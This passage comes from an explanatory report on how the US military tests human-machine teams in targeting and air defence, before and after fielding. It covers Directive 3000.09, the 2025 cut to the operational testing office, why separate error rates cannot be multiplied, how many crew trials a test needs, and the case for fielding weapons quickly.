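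The rejection rate is harder to interpret. If reviewers reject 1% of targets, the list may be excellent, or they may be approving nearly all targets regardless of their quality. Changes in the rate would be more informative. If the rate fell as the pace rose, and the list had not improved, that would support the witnesses in Congress.

The best evidence would come from planting wrong targets in exercises. Testers could take a realistic list and add sites whose records are out of date, such as a former barracks that is now a school, and sites that the software has misidentified. They would then count how many errors of each kind the reviewers caught, and how many genuine targets the reviewers wrongly rejected. If reviewers caught 50 out of 60 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 72% and 91%, which is precise enough to show whether the human model is roughly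 right. Reviewers in an exercise would be expecting errors, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on the rate in real operations.

To test whether AI helps, two groups of reviewers could check the same list of targets to the same deadline, one with Maven's checking functions and one without. They should then repeat the exercise at the pace of the first day in Iran. If the group with AI let through fewer wrong targets in total, and not just as a percentage, the defenders would have a good case. Testers should also see what happens when Palantir's new check fails to flag a bad file. Some of the staff at Central Command seem to have taken the lack of a warning from the old software as a sign that the intelligence was sound, and they would have more reason to do so with the new check in place.

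## The rules for testing human-machine teams before fielding

No public US rule appears to require the military to plant wrong targets in an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch. The rules require a lot of testing, but mostly of the machine. Where they mention people, they mainly require training and a clear display for operators.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the current text, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

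Both kinds must go through realistic developmental tests, which check the design as engineers build it, and operational tests. After the first operational test, the services must test changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The services must also certify that operators have been trained.

Autonomous weapons that the directive doesn't exempt also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring evidence about the team. But a demonstration that operators can use their judgement doesn't show how good that judgement is. The Patriot crews of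 2003 had displays, training and a way to abort a missile in flight, and an official could have confirmed this without learning how often crews noticed a false track.

The directive's glossary gives testers a better basis for testing the team. It lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a weapon's failure, and the directive requires tests to provide confidence that failures are unlikely. Together, these passages would justify measuring how often a crew and its weapon engage the wrong target, but the directive doesn't explicitly require that measurement or set a pass mark.

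The senior review also has large exemptions. It does not cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special setting seem to qualify. The kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado would therefore probably be exempt from the only check that covers displays, doctrine and training together, although the ordinary testing rules would still apply. Drone wingmen that fire only at targets a pilot has selected would also be exempt, because they are semi-autonomous.

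The directive covers only weapon systems, so Maven is probably outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Doing so could bring Maven under the directive.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

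On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping fielded systems controllable. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the new text would prevent such incidents, including those caused by AI targeting recommendations. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

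### Test law, manuals and human readiness levels

US law is clearer than the directive about who should take part in a test. It defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use "by typical military users". The test therefore has to include such users. But the law only stops a major programme from moving to full production before the test, so the first units may already have the weapon by then.

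In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational testing office issued Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, testers should also evaluate how people work with the system. A guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, but it is advisory. Neither document sets a general figure for how many of a machine's errors its operators must catch, and a single figure is unlikely to suit both a missile battery and a supply planner.

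Human readiness levels measure how far designers have progressed on the human side of a system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published the scale as a voluntary US standard in 2021. It runs from 1 to 9, like the technology readiness levels that engineers already use for hardware. At level 4, designers have finished modelling and testing parts of the job. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in an operational environment, and level 9 requires successful use in operations, with systematic monitoring of how the people and the system perform.

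The two scales are most useful together. By 2003 Patriot's automatic mode was mature technology, but nobody had tested whether ordinary crews could supervise it, so its human readiness level would have been much lower than its technology readiness level. A programme manager who had to report both would have found the gap harder to overlook. But a high level only shows that certain tests took place, and someone still has to decide how well users must perform in them.

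| Rule | Evidence about the machine | Evidence about operators | Evidence about both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, general rules | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Certified training | Implied by the definition of failure |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Reliability and safety | Adequate training and doctrine | A demonstration that people can use judgement, with no pass mark |
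| Operational test law | Effectiveness in combat conditions | Typical users must be able to use it | Yes, but often after the first units have the weapon |
| Manual 5000.101 | Performance of the AI | Part of the evaluation | Yes, with no general pass mark |
| Human readiness levels | Only as it affects users | Yes | Yes at the higher levels, but voluntary |

NATO's rules are more general. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle closely resembles the US one reproduced in Directive 3000.09, and both require testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. NATO's governability principle also requires AI applications to allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction". That gives member states a reason to test teams, but no method or threshold, and they mostly test their own weapons. A country could follow the principles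 fully and still field a system without knowing how many errors its crews would miss.

Having rules also doesn't guarantee that programmes follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials said projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

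### The 2025 cut to the testing office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to check independently that operational tests are good enough. Congress created it in 1983 after several testing scandals, including the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees testing standards for autonomous weapons and sets standards for collecting data on the weapons once they are in service.

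On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. It also ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

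The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 its staff had recovered to 45. The list of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after four years at 237 or above. Some of those programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cut in staff doesn't explain the whole drop.

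GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cut streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because a contractor managed it. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office lost its directorate for networks, space and missile defence, though a new unit took on space and strategic weapons. It also lost the senior civilian deputies who had ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Losing that seniority could matter in a dispute like the one over Patriot's 2006 software, when John Hawley's team came under pressure to support its release.

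The middle tier of acquisition is a fast route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts. Its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires those tests for autonomous weapons whichever route a programme takes, but the services can ignore that rule more easily when nobody independent reads the test plan.

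Neither GAO nor the press has identified a weapon that reached troops with a serious fault because of the cut. Outsiders will now find it harder to identify one, because the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded their return in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The Pentagon had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cut affected testing. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money.

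Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, saw the reorganisation more favourably, as a chance to rethink how testing could combine speed with soldiers' confidence in their weapons. Jones pointed to a Senate proposal for an alternative testing route, at first mainly for software. A smaller office could work if testing moved earlier and the services did more of it, and did it well. But in December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for better testing policies, and according to the letter from Congress, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them by August.

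### Why separate error rates can't be multiplied

A cheaper approach would be to test the machine and the operators separately and multiply their error rates. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and an operator working alone is wrong in 10%, both should be wrong in 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes have nothing to do with the computer's. They usually do, because a radar track that confuses the software is often confusing for a person too. People also change how they work once they have the machine, and check less if it is nearly always right. The team's real error rate is

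p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the computer's error rate, a is the share of its wrong answers that people accept, and r is the share of its right answers that people wrongly overrule. A test of the computer alone measures only p. The other two can't be measured until people use the machine, and they may change whenever p does.

Suppose operators accept 60% of the computer's wrong answers and never overrule a right one. The team then makes 30 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 5. Engineers now improve the software until it is wrong in only 2% of cases. The operators notice how good it has become, check less, and accept 90% of its mistakes. The team makes 18 errors per 1,000. The upgrade was worth having, but multiplication would have predicted only 2. (These figures are invented, and an operator who grew better at spotting the rarer errors would change them in the other direction.)

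### Accidents that begin in acquisition

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, traces military accidents to how armed forces buy software. Older theories focus on what happens after a system enters service. "Normal accidents" theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and tightly connected that small faults spread before anyone understands them. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" reply that a good safety culture can prevent most accidents. *Machine Failing* argues that both theories overlook decisions designers made years earlier.

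It mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model, in which developers write requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators get to comment mostly at the end, when changes are expensive. Accidents can follow when operators receive a confusing display, use the system in a way developers never imagined, or report a fault that everyone then accepts because it's too late to redesign anything. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

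The clearest example in the article involves an untested assumption about how soldiers would use a machine. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A visit to a battery in the field, or a phone call, might have been enough to correct that assumption.

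The article applies the theory to the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John McCain* with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. As a contrast, the article describes software that helped run the 2021 airlift from Kabul. It came from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops its programs in short cycles with users.

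Four cases can't show how much the buying process contributes to accidents. Most military software of that period came from waterfall projects, so most accidents would involve such software even if the method made no difference. The article also concedes that operators can't foresee every way they will use a system. Still, the F-16's ground collision system fits the theory well, because its designers first measured when pilots would pull up and then decided when the software should act.

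If the theory is right, a team test just before fielding comes too late to do much good, as with Patriot's 2006 software. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO calls instead for early involvement of testers, repeated tests, digital copies of the system and regular feedback from users. Simulated people can help at this early stage, but only as far as they have been validated.

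### What a good team test would include

The people in the test should be typical users with the same training that ordinary units will get. Expert crews would show what the system can do at its best, but their results would not apply to a unit that trains half as much. If typical crews can't reach the training standard, the testers should report that as a finding about the system instead of making the events easier.

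Testers should introduce some failures without warning. For an air-defence system, they could insert a false missile track late in a quiet shift, or silently switch off the equipment that receives replies from friendly aircraft. Crews will know that a test may contain surprises, so testers should also run long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and keep the details from crews who haven't yet taken part. Secret faults are dangerous when the missiles are live, so most of these tests should take place in a simulator or in an exercise without live ammunition.

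The opposing force should also be free to try things the designers didn't plan for, since Patriot crews made errors in later tests especially when events went off script. This freedom makes it harder to compare crews, because each one faces a different fight. Testers can solve this by giving every crew the same set of planted errors and letting the rest of the battle develop freely.

As in the laboratory experiments, testers should record what crews decide and how long they take to decide, and use questionnaires only to help explain the results. Running some of the same events with the machine alone, and some with people alone, would show whether the team performs better than either does alone.

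Retesting after updates is the hardest part to organise. Directive 3000.09 concentrates on whether a change has damaged the machine's safety features. But an update can leave those features intact and still make the team perform worse, for example by moving a warning to a corner of the screen or making the software so accurate that operators stop checking it. Testers could repeat a short core test with new crews whenever an update changes what operators see or decide, and use automated checks for other updates.

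Somebody must also set the pass mark before the test begins and take responsibility for the result. In Patriot's 2006 test, nobody had to act on the training failures. If a crew's failure to catch errors counted against the whole programme, the programme manager would have to fix the display, the software or the training before more units received the weapon.

### How many trials it takes

To claim with 95% confidence that a team fails in fewer than 1% of engagements, the Army would need 299 independent trials with no failures. A team that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure, and this first drops below 5% at n = 299. If the team fails once, the Army would need 473 trials in total.

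Trials with the same crew aren't independent. A crew that misses one false track may well miss the next, because its members share the same training and habits. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ is the correlation between results within a crew. For 300 trials split evenly among 10 crews, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. Even with no failures, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%, rather than below 1%.

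The Army would need more crews, because more trials with the same ten would never be enough. At that correlation, each crew can contribute at most the equivalent of ten independent trials, however many it runs, so ten crews can contribute at most 100.

| Trials per crew | Crews needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 | 1,170 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 5 | 84 | 420 |
| 1 | 299 | 299 |

The formula is an approximation, and nobody knows the real correlation for a new system. But the table shows that the main difficulty is getting enough crews. If each trial takes half an hour, 570 of them fill about seven working weeks in one simulator, which is manageable. Taking 57 trained crews away from their units is much harder, given that the United States and its allies had about 60 Patriot batteries in the whole 2003 war.

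It takes far fewer crews to show that a human model is badly wrong. Suppose designers assume that crews catch 90% of the computer's errors. Testers plant one error for each of ten crews, and only five crews catch it. If the designers were right, a result that bad would occur in fewer than two of every thousand such tests. Ten crews and a day or two in a simulator could have exposed a weakness as large as the one the Patriot inquiries suspected, but they could not have proved the system safe.

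### The case for fielding quickly

Testing takes time, and people can die while they wait for a weapon. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, when he announced changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, a careful programme that delivers late only moves the danger from testing to combat. In its 2026 review of major weapons, GAO describes the result of earlier reforms as a continuation of slow, linear development.

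Delays in fielding a system can lead to avoidable deaths. While the ground collision system was still in development, the United States was losing about one F-16 pilot a year in crashes that the system could have prevented. Better testing was one reason pilots later accepted it, but an imperfect version delivered five years sooner might have saved several lives.

Small drones have made the argument more urgent because they are cheap and change quickly. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to reform the long approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone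 guidance*).

Software may also change faster than anyone can test it with people. Engineers kept changing the software of DARPA's AI-flown fighter during its flight tests. In September 2026 the Pentagon introduced procedures for developing software with AI, which could speed up such changes further (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If a team test takes seven weeks and developers release a new version every week, the results describe a version that has already been replaced.

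Tests also cannot reproduce war. Crews in a simulator know that nobody will die, and the enemy in an exercise is usually less inventive than a real one. In 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but that Russian jamming cut this to about 6% within six weeks. Years of testing had not prepared the shell for an opponent who could study it in use.

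Ukrainian units have learned quickly by using new weapons in combat. Drone makers there often talk directly to front-line operators and change radios or software within weeks when Russian jamming changes. *Machine Failing* finds that US programmes lack this feedback from users. In early 2023, Ukrainian soldiers learned to run Patriot in about ten weeks at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, far less than the usual course. By May they had shot down a Kinzhal, a missile Russia had advertised as almost impossible to intercept. They were already experienced air defenders, but a rule requiring the full course would have left Kyiv less protected that spring.

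### Learning by use and limited early fielding

These are good arguments against long tests of every system, but they are weaker against short ones. Suppose a new weapon would save two soldiers a week. If a test delayed it by six months, 52 soldiers would die who could have been saved, and few tests could prevent that many deaths. A one-week test would mean two such deaths, but it would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-five chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise kill twenty people. The case for testing is stronger in peacetime, when the weapon isn't yet saving anyone.

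Learning by use also works better for failures that show up quickly. When jamming brings down a drone, its operator knows within seconds, and the maker can hear about it the same day. A crew's habit of accepting false tracks may have no visible effect for years, until a friendly aircraft is in the wrong place. Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft in the 2003 war, so learning from experience alone would have taken many such wars and more deaths.

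The war in Ukraine has also shown that rushing a weapon to soldiers can gain very little if they lose trust in it. In 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described a ground-launched version of an air-dropped weapon that the United States had rushed to Ukraine after minimal testing. It failed because of jamming, dirt and other conditions in the field. LaPlante said that soldiers fighting for their lives will try such a weapon about three times and then throw it aside.

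No test reproduces war, but a bad result is still worth acting on. A crew that misses most of the planted errors in a calm simulator is unlikely to do better when it is frightened and short of time. A pass proves little about combat, because a crew that catches every planted error in the simulator may still miss one under fire.

A compromise is to field a system early but limit what it may do. A few units could get an air-defence weapon after a short team test, use it only where friendly aircraft don't fly, and approve every shot themselves. Testers would watch how the crews behave and lift the limits as evidence accumulated. This would give soldiers some protection quickly and let them shape later versions.

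The Army at first set such a limit on Patriot, telling units not to use the automatic mode. The Scud attacks of 1991 were a good reason to drop the limit, but nobody measured whether crews could supervise the mode before its use became routine. A limit is safer if someone outside the programme must approve lifting it, based on results with real crews.

Monitoring must cover more than accidents, which are too rare to be a useful measure on their own. Airport X-ray machines, for example, sometimes add the image of a weapon to a passenger's bag, then display a message that it was a test. This lets managers measure how many weapons screeners miss during ordinary work. Putting false missiles on a live Patriot display would be reckless, but crews could face them regularly in the system's training mode. The results would also show whether crews had become less vigilant since the system was fielded.

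All this requires people to collect the data and the authority to act on it. Directive 3000.09 assigns much of that work to the office that Hegseth cut. The Pentagon could reasonably spend less on testing before fielding if it spent more on monitoring systems afterwards, but so far it has reduced the staff responsible for both.
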